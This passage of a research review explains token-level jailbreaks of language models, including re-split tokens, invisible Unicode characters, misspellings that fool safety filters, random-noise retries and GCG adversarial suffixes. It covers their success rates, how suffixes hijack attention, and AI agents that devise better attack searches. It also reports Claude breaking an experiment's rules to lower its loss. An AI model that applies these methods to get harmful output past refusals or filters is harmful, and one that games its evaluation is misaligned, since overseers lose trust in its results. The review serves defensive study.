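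The AdvTok attack replaces random sampling with a search. It starts with a random split of the request into tokens and tries small changes to that split. At each step, it keeps the change that makes the model most likely to open its reply by agreeing. The search requires access to the model's token probabilities.

The table compares AdvTok with three other attacks, all of which change the text. GCG, the suffix search mentioned earlier, adds an optimised string. AutoDAN evolves a passage to put before and after the request, and FFA puts the request into a fixed fictional frame. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies to the 520 requests in the AdvBench collection, and the figures are the share it rated as extremely harmful.

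| Input | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical split, no attack | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| AdvTok | 23.7% | 6.1% | 10.8% |
| GCG | 7.2% | 20.1% | 1.3% |
| AutoDAN | 3.4% | 49.3% | 18.5% |
| FFA | 1.2% | 2.6% | 24.3% |
| AutoDAN + AdvTok | 6.2% | 43.5% | 55.1% |

The first two rows are good evidence that a split can weaken refusal. The text is the same in both, and each figure is an average over 32 replies per request, so the attack got no more tries than the baseline. But AdvTok was the best single attack only on Llama 3. On a second collection of 100 requests, it only raised Gemma 2's rate from 0.1% to 1.4%. The gap in refusal training therefore varies a lot between models, and the three tested here are small. The comparison also has no row for random splits, so it doesn't show how much the search adds beyond the effect of an arbitrary unusual split.

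Unsafe replies became rarer when GlitchPatch re-split glitch tokens. This is compatible with AdvTok's seemingly opposite result, because GlitchPatch replaces one badly trained token and leaves the rest of the request in its canonical split, while AdvTok can re-split the whole request and looks for splits that make the model comply.

Altered splits also made safety classifiers, which are separate models that label requests as safe or unsafe, miss more requests. Geh and colleagues tested two classifiers on the splits they had found for the chat models. Llama Guard missed 3.3% of the AdvBench requests in canonical form and 16.2% in altered form. ShieldGemma was already a poor filter for these requests, missing 53.3% in canonical form and 63.3% in altered form.

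An attacker can't choose how text is split through an ordinary chat window, because the provider's tokenizer receives plain text and produces the canonical split. Geh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that many closed models also withhold the probabilities that the search needs. *Tokenization Confusion* (2025), an article from the security company SpecterOps, likewise notes that the applications the company's testers examine take API calls or web forms, not individual tokens. The direct attack therefore matters mainly for open-weight models and for any service that accepts token IDs.

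### Invisible characters

Changing the characters in a text changes its tokens, even when the provider splits the text into tokens. Some characters are invisible, so the text can still look the same to a person. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes 256 variation selectors, which change how the character before them looks. One of them turns a plain check mark into a coloured emoji. They have no visible effect after an ordinary letter, but they survive copying and pasting, and most tokenizers turn each one into three or four tokens.

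Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models*, added 800 to 1,200 invisible Unicode variation selectors, or more than 3,000 tokens, to harmful questions. They used an automated search to find the sequence most likely to make the model begin its reply by agreeing. On 50 questions, the optimised sequences succeeded 100% of the time on Vicuna 13B and Mistral 7B, 98% on Llama 2 7B and 80% on Llama 3.1 8B. The unmodified questions succeeded 12% of the time on Mistral and never on the other three.

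Gao and colleagues also tested random sequences of selectors, which succeeded between 0% and 28% of the time. So the particular sequence matters far more than the presence of invisible characters. The attack is in effect an invisible adversarial suffix. It acts on the model itself, and an attacker could submit it as text unless the service strips such characters first. But finding a sequence that works requires the model's probabilities, and all four models tested date from 2023 or 2024.

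Invisible characters can also spell out a hidden message, which is a form of prompt injection. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, tested five models through their APIs: GPT-5.2, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each of 30 trivia questions contained an invisible instruction to give a different, wrong answer. The instructions were encoded in two ways, one using eight invisible characters per letter and the other using one.

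The models followed the hidden instruction at most 1.1% of the time when they had no tools and no hint that anything was hidden. When they could run Python code but still had no hint, the rate was between 0% and 11%. With both the tool and a hint in the system prompt, it reached 98–100% in the worst combinations. Under these conditions, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the messages in the first encoding but almost none in the second, while Claude Opus 4 followed all of the messages in the second.

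Graves treats the results with hints as a measure of what the models can decode, because an attacker who controls only a web page or an email can't put hints in the system prompt. The experiment affected the models themselves rather than a filter, but it didn't test refusals because the hidden instructions were harmless. The invisible tokens mainly served to carry the message. When the attack succeeded, the model typically wrote code to decode the message and then followed the decoded instructions. The newest of the five models, GPT-5.2, dates from before 2026.

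### Misspellings that get past a filter

A filter can be easier to fool than the model behind it. *The TokenBreak Attack* (Evans, Schulz and Yeung, 2025), from the security company HiddenLayer, describes how adding letters to words can get text past classifiers that detect prompt injection, toxic language or spam. For example, if a filter blocks questions about soup and a user writes "asoup", the filter's tokenizer might split the word into "as" and "oup". The filter then never receives the token "soup", which it has learned to flag. A chat model would probably read "asoup" as a typo and answer anyway.

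The attack worked on filters whose tokenizers use BPE or a related method called WordPiece, but not on those that use Unigram. A Unigram tokenizer compares different ways of splitting the text and picks the most probable one, which in this example would likely be "a" and "soup". This result doesn't show that Unigram filters are safe from other attacks.

*TokenBreak* (2025), the accompanying paper, describes the effect as a misclassification, so the attack acts on the filter and not on the model behind it. It helps an attacker only if that model still understands the altered text. This is plausible, because Zheng and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models coped well with splits they seemed to treat as misspellings. Providers' current filters may behave differently from those tested for *TokenBreak* in 2025.

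*Emoji Attack* (2024) found a similar weakness in judge models used to filter harmful content. Inserting a space or another character inside a word changes its tokens, and even small changes like this could make judges such as Llama Guard and WildGuard label harmful text as safe.

### Improbable pairs of tokens

Many tokenizers work with bytes, and most characters outside the English alphabet take two to four bytes. The merging procedure can create a token that holds only some of a character's bytes. Land and Bartolo found many such fragments among the under-trained tokens they identified. A fragment isn't valid text on its own, but two adjacent fragments can be, and then a user can type or paste the pair.

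Jang and colleagues study such combinations in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (a bigram is a pair of neighbouring tokens). Such a pair would probably make the model malfunction, much as a glitch token does. This does not imply that the model would comply with a request it normally refuses. Showing that would require the same controls as for glitch tokens, and a separate test on any 2026 model, because a new tokenizer may not contain the same fragments.

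### Random noise and ten thousand tries

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) varied harmful requests at random, without a guided search. Their program scrambled letters, changed capitals and altered individual characters, while keeping each request readable. It sent up to 10,000 variants of a request, stopping when the model gave a harmful reply. Of 159 requests, 89% succeeded on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 100 attempts per request, 50% succeeded on GPT-4o, at a total cost of about $9.

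A single attempt without noise succeeded on 0.6% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but one attempt is the wrong baseline for 10,000 noisy ones. Hughes and colleagues also compared 500 noisy variants with 500 repeats of the unaltered request. The variants succeeded on 24% to 68% of requests, depending on the model, which was 3.5 to 22 times the rate for plain repeats, so the noise did help. They also read every output their judge had flagged, so false alarms explain less of this result than they would in a fully automated study, although they counted incomplete answers as successes.

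The noise affected the models themselves. The experimenters had switched off the Gemini models' optional safety filter, and the attack succeeded on half of the requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro. But a successful variant produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time when they sent it again. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the method works by adding variety to the input, which gives an unlikely harmful reply more chances to appear. Noise changes both the spelling and how the text is split into tokens, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

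They also found that the success rate (ASR) after N attempts roughly followed a power law,

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

where a and b are constants fitted for each model. Fitted to the first 1,000 attempts on text requests, the formula predicted the rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the law is a clean one. Curves like this can arise simply from averaging over requests with very different chances of success, because the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones hold out for thousands of attempts. The shape then depends partly on which requests the experimenter chose. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both date from 2024, and neither their success rates nor their fitted curves can stand in for a test of a 2026 model.

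## How can an optimised string of nonsense suppress a refusal?

A search for an adversarial suffix tests token swaps and keeps only those that make the wanted reply more likely. This works better than random typing noise, which gets past a refusal by luck, often after hundreds of tries. The resulting string usually looks like nonsense because the search doesn't select for readable text. It works largely by changing the first few words of the reply, which in many models determine whether the model refuses. Experiments on small open-weight models have also begun to show what such a string does inside the model.

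### Triggers for film reviews

The idea is older than chat assistants. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes short token sequences that push a model towards a chosen output whatever text follows them. One target was a program that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The search started with a repeated filler word and replaced the words step by step, ending with three unrelated ones. Wallace and colleagues had barred words that express an opinion, so the search could not simply insert "terrible". Adding the three words to the start of every review cut the program's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

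Some triggers exploit a pattern the model has learned. Another model in the study read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first. Adding one common negative word to the start of the second sentence made it label 99.43% of the valid pairs as contradictions. Wallace and colleagues link these triggers to known biases in the training data, so the model had probably learned to treat a negative word as a sign of contradiction. A trigger that looks arbitrary to a reader may therefore be informative to the model.

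The same search found a trigger that made GPT-2 continue harmless prompts with racist text. But GPT-2 had no safety training, so the trigger did not have to overcome a refusal.

### Making an agreeable opening more likely

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used the idea to attack chat models with GCG, the suffix search mentioned earlier. As the target for the search, they chose the opening of a reply that agrees and repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is a soup recipe". A complete harmful answer would be too narrow a target, because many other answers would serve an attacker equally well. Repeating the request keeps the model on the subject. If the target were only "Sure", the search might find a suffix that amounts to "never mind, tell me a joke", and the model would agree to that.

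The search tries to minimise a quantity called the loss:

L = −log p(target reply | request + suffix)

Here p is the probability that the model's reply starts with the target phrase. The program calculates p by multiplying the probabilities of the phrase's tokens, each given everything before it. The loss grows as p shrinks, and it would reach zero only if p were 1.

Suppose a garden centre runs a chat model with instructions to discuss only gardening, so the model normally declines to give a soup recipe. The attacker's target is "Sure, here is a soup recipe". At first the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.002. If the reply began with "Sure", the rest of the phrase would have a probability of 0.5, so the whole target has a probability of 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001, and the loss is 6.9. After many swaps in the suffix, the probability of "Sure" rises to 0.4. The target's probability is then 0.4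 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the loss is 1.6.

The target phrase has become 200 times as likely, entirely because its first token, "Sure", has become more likely. The rest of the phrase was never improbable after "Sure".

### Why the search needs the model's weights

Zou and colleagues used suffixes of 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 ways to swap a single token, far too many to test at every step. GCG narrows the choice with a gradient, which measures how fast the loss would change if the input changed slightly. The model computes with embeddings, so the program can estimate how the loss would change if the embedding at one position moved slightly towards another token's embedding. A single backward calculation through the model gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the suffix.

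For each position, GCG shortlists the 256 tokens with the best estimates. It then picks 512 of the shortlisted swaps at random, runs the model on each, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. After 500 rounds it has tested about 256,000 suffixes.

The tests are necessary because the gradient estimates the effect of a tiny change, and replacing a whole token is a large one. In the soup example, the gradient might predict that putting "kettle" in the fourth position would lower the loss by 0.8, and that "autumn" would lower it by 0.5. When the program runs the model on both, "kettle" might raise the loss by 0.3 and "autumn" might lower it by 0.4. The program would keep "autumn" and start the next round with it in place.

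Only someone with the model's weights can calculate the gradient. The tests also require token probabilities, which are unavailable for many closed models. To use GCG against a closed model, an attacker therefore has to run the search on an open-weight model and try the result on the closed one, where it may not work.

A suffix that works on many requests is called universal. To find one, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for 25 requests and looked for swaps that lowered the total. They began with one request and added another each time the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. The resulting suffix for Vicuna 7B succeeded on 98 of 100 new requests, and the one for Llama 2 7B Chat succeeded on 84. When they used GCG to optimise a separate suffix for each of 100 requests, it succeeded on 99 for Vicuna but only 56 for Llama 2. Oddly, the shared suffix did better on Llama 2 than the tailored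 ones, perhaps because a search on a single request can lower the loss through quirks of one exact phrase, while a search on 25 requests has to find something more general.

GCG itself contributed considerably to these results. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, uses the same kind of gradient but chooses one position in advance at each step and tests replacements only there. AutoPrompt's universal suffix succeeded on 35% of the new requests to Llama 2.

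### Why the first few words can decide the reply

Each new token of a reply depends partly on the reply so far, and few texts begin with "Sure, here is a soup recipe" and then decline to give one. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mostly doesn't teach a model to stop at that point, though it could. They think training changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply and leaves those of later tokens much as they were, which they call shallow safety alignment.

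The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer | first token)

If training pushes the first factor close to zero, the product is also close to zero and the model looks safe. But the second factor can stay near 1, and then anything that restores the first token also restores the rest.

Qi and colleagues tested this by fixing the start of the reply, first on Llama 2 7B without any safety training. With no fixed opening, the model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of their test requests. When they made each reply begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, so the opening alone prevented most of the harmful answers that safety training is meant to prevent.

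They also ran the reverse experiment on the safety-trained chat version, which gave almost no harmful answers on its own. When its reply already contained the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued with harmful content in 42.1% of cases, and with 40 tokens the rate rose to 57.0%. These results are causal, because Qi and colleagues changed the opening and the rest of the reply changed with it. They also compared the two versions' token probabilities throughout harmful answers. The chat version differed most from the version without safety training over the first few tokens, as shallow alignment would predict, but this comparison is only descriptive.

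Refusals also tend to begin the same way. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2 7B Chat 50 harmful requests. All of its refusals started with the token "I", and 96% started with "I cannot fulfill". "I" can begin almost any sentence, but this model seems to have learned to follow it with "cannot" after a harmful request. Gu and colleagues used this finding to build a defence that sets the first token of the reply, and they report that it makes harmful output much rarer. If one token can have this effect, it is less surprising that a suffix can suppress a refusal by displacing that token.

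Qi and colleagues suggest that training is shallow because of the examples it uses. People who write example answers for training rarely write one that starts to help with a harmful request and then refuses halfway. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own replies, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful continuation that could lower its score.

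Further training on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal reduced GCG's success rate against Llama 2 7B Chat from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests. Half of the safety training still used ordinary refusals from the first word, so some of the improvement may come from extra refusal training in general. But when a reply was started with five harmful tokens, the rate at which the model continued harmfully fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, which suggests that the halfway refusals caused much of the improvement. GCG still succeeded 19.0% of the time, so it doesn't depend entirely on shallow alignment.

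How far into a response a model's safety training reaches seems to depend on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a standard method with one that trains in stages, measuring how strongly each suppresses the tokens of unsafe responses. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the staged method suppressed them 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one, on average across three models. A suffix that changes only the opening of a response should therefore work better against some models than others.

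### What a suffix does inside the model

For every token it processes, a model computes a long list of numbers, its activations, and updates them layer by layer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a pattern in these numbers that controls refusal. They averaged the activations for harmful instructions and for harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, r, is a direction in the space of activations. If r̂ is the same direction scaled to length one, then

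x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

removes from the activations x whatever lies along that direction and leaves everything else in place.

When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from the activations of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts such a direction from two newer models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and checks it in the same way. Other work has since found several distinct refusal directions, so calling it a "single" direction is probably too strong.

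Arditi and colleagues then examined one adversarial suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful requests with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. With no suffix or a random one, the activations at the last token before the reply pointed strongly along the refusal direction. With the adversarial suffix, they looked much like the activations for harmless requests.

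The comparison with random suffixes shows that the particular tokens caused the change in activity, but not that this change caused the model to comply. To test that, the researchers would have to restore the refusal direction while the suffix was present and see whether the refusal returned. The removal experiments make such a link plausible, but the suffix analysis only shows that weaker refusal activity and compliance occur together.

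The same analysis suggests how the suffix weakens the refusal direction. Models pass information between tokens through attention, in which each token takes in a weighted mix of information from the tokens before it at each layer. Arditi and colleagues looked at the eight attention components that contributed most to the refusal direction. These components normally took most of their information from the request, but with the adversarial suffix they took it mainly from the suffix.

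Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested the role of attention directly. They made 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each optimised on one request, and tried them on 741 harmful requests. In 1,000 of the successful attacks, they then blocked the flow of information from the suffix to different groups of later tokens. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked the path to the chat template's tokens, which come between the suffix and the reply. Blocking the other paths made attacks fail only occasionally.

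They also tried to make failed attacks succeed. In 300 failed attacks, they replaced the attention output at the template tokens with the output from a successful attack on the same request. Most of the attacks then succeeded, even though the input text still contained the suffix that had failed. Together, the two interventions are strong evidence that, on this model, a GCG suffix acts mainly through the last few template tokens.

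A model may assess a request at these tokens. Zhao and colleagues had earlier found that activity at the template's last token reflected whether a model would refuse. Similarly, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that when the marker for the assistant's turn was inserted partway through a reply, activity at the marker distinguished harmful from harmless content much better than activity at the reply's own tokens. These findings are correlational, but they fit the results for suffixes.

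To measure how much a suffix dominates the template tokens, Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated each part's share of the information arriving at the last one:

share(T) = (Y_T · Y) / ‖Y‖²

Y is everything that attention adds to that token at one layer, and Y_T is the part that comes from a group of tokens T, such as the suffix. The shares of all tokens add up to 1. In some layers, GCG suffixes supplied nearly all of Y and the harmful request almost none. They contributed more than one and a half times as much as other kinds of suffix, including handwritten jailbreak instructions. The model can presumably still answer the request because the reply's tokens can draw on it directly.

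The link between this dominance and universality is weaker. Across 350 suffixes, those with a larger share at one of the middle-to-late layers tended to work on more requests, with a correlation of 0.55. To test whether the link was causal, Ben-Tov and colleagues changed the search to reward attention from the template tokens to the suffix. The average suffix then worked on 20.9% of requests instead of 11.2% for Gemma 2 2B, and on 9.5% instead of 2.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B the gain was small, from 35.1% to 38.6%. In another test, they weakened the strongest 1% of attention connections from the user's text to the template tokens. The success rate of a set of GCG attacks fell from 60% to between 9% and 24% on the three models. These results support a causal role for attention, although the uneven gains suggest that other factors also make a suffix universal.

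In these experiments, suffixes also affected what the model wrote after an agreeable opening such as "Sure", although the search had optimised them only to produce that opening. Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the blocking test with the opening already in place. For most suffixes, blocking the path to the template tokens still made more than 60% of the attacks fail. Prefilled openings were also more effective with many GCG suffixes than with a meaningless string of punctuation.

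### AI agents that improve the search

Since 2023, researchers have published many variants of GCG. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents can devise better ones. The agents wrote and tested search programs, which then looked for the attack strings.

In the main experiments the agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in a loop. It received the code and results of 33 existing methods, including GCG and Wallace and colleagues' triggers. In each round it proposed a new method, wrote the program, tested it within a fixed limit on computation, and used the result to plan the next round. The revised paper reports three kinds of test:

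| Target | What the score measures | Limit on computation (operations) | Best existing method | Best method from the agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | Harmful requests that it labels as safe (40 requests) | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 47.5% | 80% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | Replies that consist of one set word, "Hacked" (50 tasks) | 10¹⁸ | 82% | 100% |
| Five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters | Average loss on ten random tokens (lower is better) | 10¹⁷ | 2.51 | 1.85 |

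GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B is an open-weight model from OpenAI that checks messages for other models. The target reply skipped its reasoning and went straight to a verdict of "safe", so the 80% is the share of dangerous requests that would pass the filter. A chat model behind the filter could still refuse them, and none of these scores measures how often a chat assistant gave harmful help.

The 100% refers to prompt injection. Meta-SecAlign-70B was specially trained to ignore instructions in untrusted content, but the attack made it output "Hacked" instead of carrying out a harmless task. The agents had developed the methods on other models, using random target tokens, so the result is good evidence that the improved searches work beyond the models and task they were developed on. Forcing a long, detailed answer would be harder than forcing a single word.

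The limits on computation are similar to the amount used in the original GCG experiments. By the formula in *Claudini*, 10¹⁷ operations allow roughly 290,000 tests of a 15-token suffix with a ten-token target on a model with 7 billion parameters. The comparison between methods is fair in this respect. The researchers also used 100 trials to tune each of 25 existing methods for the second and third tests.

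The 80% figure is probably somewhat too high. It is the highest score from two runs of about 100 versions each, and *Claudini* selected that version by its success on the same 40 requests. Each request changes the rate by 2.5 points. But the best version from the other run reached 75%, so selection alone is unlikely to explain the advantage over 47.5%.

The gains were also uneven. On Llama 2 7B, the agents' two best methods did worse than GCG, with average losses of 4.17 and 4.49, compared with 4.15 for ordinary GCG and 3.05 for GCG with tuned settings (lower is better). Most of the agents' progress came from combining parts of published methods and adjusting settings. Claude Opus 4.6's best loss in the development test was 0.12 when it started with all 33 methods and 2.12 when it started with GCG alone.

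All the new methods still require the target model's weights. The experiments included five gradient-free methods, whose average losses on random tokens ranged from 10.5 to 15.7, compared with 4.4 for GCG. These losses don't show how the gradient-free methods would perform in a real attack, because some were tested without their jailbreak-specific features and several gradient-based methods did just as badly.

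### A low loss can still end in a refusal

The loss covers only the target phrase. In the garden centre example, a loss of 1.6 means the model would begin with "Sure, here is a soup recipe" about one time in five. At temperature zero, it might never do so, because another first word could still be more likely than "Sure". Even if the reply begins with the target, the model can still go on to refuse. Ben-Tov and colleagues put such failures in a separate category, with the example "Sure, I'll help you. I cannot."

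A suffix can also have a low loss on the request used in the search and fail on others. In the filter experiment in *Claudini*, one existing method reached a training loss of 0.01, but its loss on new requests was 1.23 and it succeeded on only 30% of them. The agents' best method had a training loss of 0.13, a loss of 0.23 on new requests, and a success rate of 80%. Towards the end of one run, Claude broke the rules, for example by making the suffix longer than allowed and reusing its best earlier suffix, which lowered its training loss but did not help on new requests.

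Success rates for the same attack differ for similar reasons. Zou and colleagues' universal suffix worked on 84% of new requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. In HarmBench, a standard set of tests cited by Arditi and colleagues, GCG succeeded on only 34.5% of requests to the same model, even with a separate suffix for each request. Without a suffix, the model answered none of the requests, so the attack had an effect, but the size of that effect depended on the requests, the judge and the instructions given to the model. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found GCG ineffective on both models it examined and used suffixes from another source.

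Some early studies did not check whether the answer was useful. Zou and colleagues describe a success as a reasonable attempt to carry out the request. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which follows their scoring procedure, counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of 29 phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "illegal". Like the phrase search that Zhao and colleagues used, this rule can count nonsense as a success. It can also count a useful answer as a refusal, for example if the answer warns that something is illegal.

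## Do strings found on open models work on deployed ones?

In 2023, some suffixes that researchers had optimised on small open-weight models also worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though hardly ever on Claude 2. Later experiments suggest that such transfer is unreliable. It seems to depend on how similar the two models are and on the second model's safety training. Researchers have also attacked deployed models directly, without access to their weights, but much of the success of those attacks came from readable instructions.

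### From Vicuna to ChatGPT

Zou and colleagues optimised three suffixes on open-weight chat models to attack models whose weights are private. They used Vicuna 7B and 13B together for two suffixes, and added Guanaco 7B and 13B for the third. They then appended the suffixes to 388 new harmful requests and sent these to five commercial models. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
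|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request + plain instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| At least one of these four suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

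The plain instruction in the second row is a useful control because the suffixes were not complete nonsense. One contained a readable instruction to repeat the first sentence and put "Sure" in it. If those words explained the whole effect, the plain instruction should have worked about as well, but on GPT-4 it succeeded on 13.1% of requests, compared with 34.5% for the better Vicuna suffix. However, the comparison doesn't include a random suffix of the same length.

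The last row uses the loosest measure of success, with up to four attempts per request. The PaLM 2 figures include even more attempts, because Zou and colleagues sampled its replies randomly and counted a success if any of eight complied. The 66.0% may therefore draw on as many as 32 replies per request. Retries alone are unlikely to explain that result, since the bare requests scored 0%, apparently under the same eight-reply rule.

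Joining the suffixes together helped on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4, which more often failed to understand the input and replied with a request for clarification. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rephrasing each request that still failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked. The researchers don't report how often the rephrased requests worked without a suffix.

The best result on Claude 2 was 2.1%, or about eight of 388 requests. Zou and colleagues suspected that a filter in Claude's chat interface had blocked some requests before they reached the model. They also got Claude 2 to comply in a few cases by starting with a word game that replaced the key terms, but the game relies on wording rather than unusual tokens, and they describe its success as anecdotal.

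GPT-3.5 may have been an unusually easy target, because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's replies. Research on image recognition had already shown that attacks transfer better between a model and its imitation than between unrelated models. To test this explanation, Zou and colleagues proposed building similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4. They did try suffixes optimised on Llama models trained on Claude's outputs, and these suffixes had the highest average success across a group of closed models. But that average doesn't show whether they worked especially well on Claude.

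Success on the closed models rose during the first half of the search as the loss fell. It declined later, when the loss levelled off, probably because the search had begun to fit the suffix to quirks of the open models. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, also attributes the poor transfer of text jailbreaks to this kind of overfitting. The suffix with the lowest loss on an open model is therefore not necessarily the best one to try on a deployed model.

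### Thirteen open models

Within months, *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) reported that GCG suffixes optimised on Vicuna 7B did much worse on other models. *Can Reinforcement Learning Unlock the Hidden Dangers in Aligned Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that moving from Vicuna to Mistral cut the success rate of suffixes tailored to single requests from 99% to 51%, while a universal suffix's success rate on new requests fell only from 98% to 87%. Adapting the suffixes to Mistral by reinforcement learning raised the rates by four or five percentage points. All these rates are probably too high, because they count any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. Mistral is also an easy target, since it answered some harmful questions without any attack in experiments by Gao and colleagues.

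Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer on 13 open-weight models. Like Zou and colleagues, they ran GCG on Vicuna and Guanaco models, and they made three suffixes for each of three sets of source models. They report the change in success rate:

ΔASR = ASR with the suffix − ASR without it

This measure takes account of models that already answer some harmful requests. If a suffix made a model more cautious, the change was recorded as zero. The safety classifier Llama Guard judged the replies.

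The results depended largely on how developers had trained the models to refuse. Six of the 13 models had preference training for safety, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. The others had learned only by imitating example answers. Some suffixes worked on two of these, MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco 7B, but not on a third, OpenChat 3.5 7B. On three of the preference-trained models, Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B Chat and Starling 7B-β, the average change was zero.

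Meade and colleagues also optimised suffixes on nine combinations of preference-trained models, but found no consistent transfer to other models. Suffixes optimised on Llama 2 7B Chat failed on Llama 2 13B Chat, and vice versa, although the two models belong to the same family. Even suffixes optimised directly on the 13B model raised the attack's success rate on it by only 4 points on average.

This seems to conflict with the 84% that Zou and colleagues reported for a universal suffix on Llama 2 7B Chat. When Meade and colleagues repeated that experiment, scoring by refusal phrases, their three suffixes gave very different results, so a single GCG run is a poor guide to what the method usually achieves. For transfer to open-weight models, Zou and colleagues report the best of three suffixes on each model, while Meade and colleagues report the average. The best result matters more to a defender,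 because an attacker can try all three, but the average is a better estimate of what one new string will do.

To examine the role of training, Meade and colleagues trained the base model behind Llama 2 7B Chat on example answers only. For one version, the examples were the chat model's own replies. Without a suffix, this version gave harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of requests across five collections, compared with 0% for the chat model. But within the first few steps of its search, GCG found suffixes that made this version give harmful answers.

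It's less clear that preference training provides this resistance. Llama 2 7B Chat also had more extensive safety training than the copy, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the amount. GPT-3.5 is also an exception, because Meade and colleagues class it as preference-trained but still reproduced the transfer to it when they scored replies by refusal phrases. They saw little transfer to GPT-4. GPT-3.5's link to Vicuna could explain the difference between the two models.

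### Measuring how far a suffix moves a model from refusal

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked inside four small open-weight models for measures that predict transfer. They ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, producing 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried suffixes on requests they had not been optimised for. A language model judged the replies and agreed with human checks 98.65% of the time.

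Their most important measure uses the refusal direction r, the pattern of activity that Arditi and colleagues linked to refusal. If x is the model's activation for the bare request and x_s is its activation with the suffix, then

push = (x − x_s) · r

A large push means that the suffix has greatly weakened the refusal signal. Ball and colleagues also measured how strong this signal was before they added a suffix, and how far the suffix moved the activations in other directions. They combined the measures in a statistical model of whether each attack succeeded:

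| Measure | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push away from refusal | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Refusal signal without a suffix | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Shift in other directions | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Share of variation explained | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

The first three rows show how the logarithm of the odds of success changes when a measure rises by one standard deviation. For Qwen, such a rise in the push multiplies the odds by e^3.05, or about 21, which would raise a 1% chance of success to about 18%. For Llama 3.2, the same rise would raise a 1% chance only to about 3%.

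This strong link is not very surprising, because the push measures how much the suffix has already weakened the signal for refusal. To test whether the link is useful, Ball and colleagues changed the GCG search to favour suffixes with a larger push. On Llama 3.2, the success rate rose from 1.38% to 2.14% at the best of six settings. The increase supports a causal role for the push but is small in absolute terms.

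Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests to the same model. Ball and colleagues analysed transfer between models only for Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, the harder model to attack, transferred to Qwen better than Qwen's suffixes did to Llama 3.2. For transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, a larger push again predicted success (coefficient 1.34). In the other direction, too few attacks succeeded to reveal a pattern.

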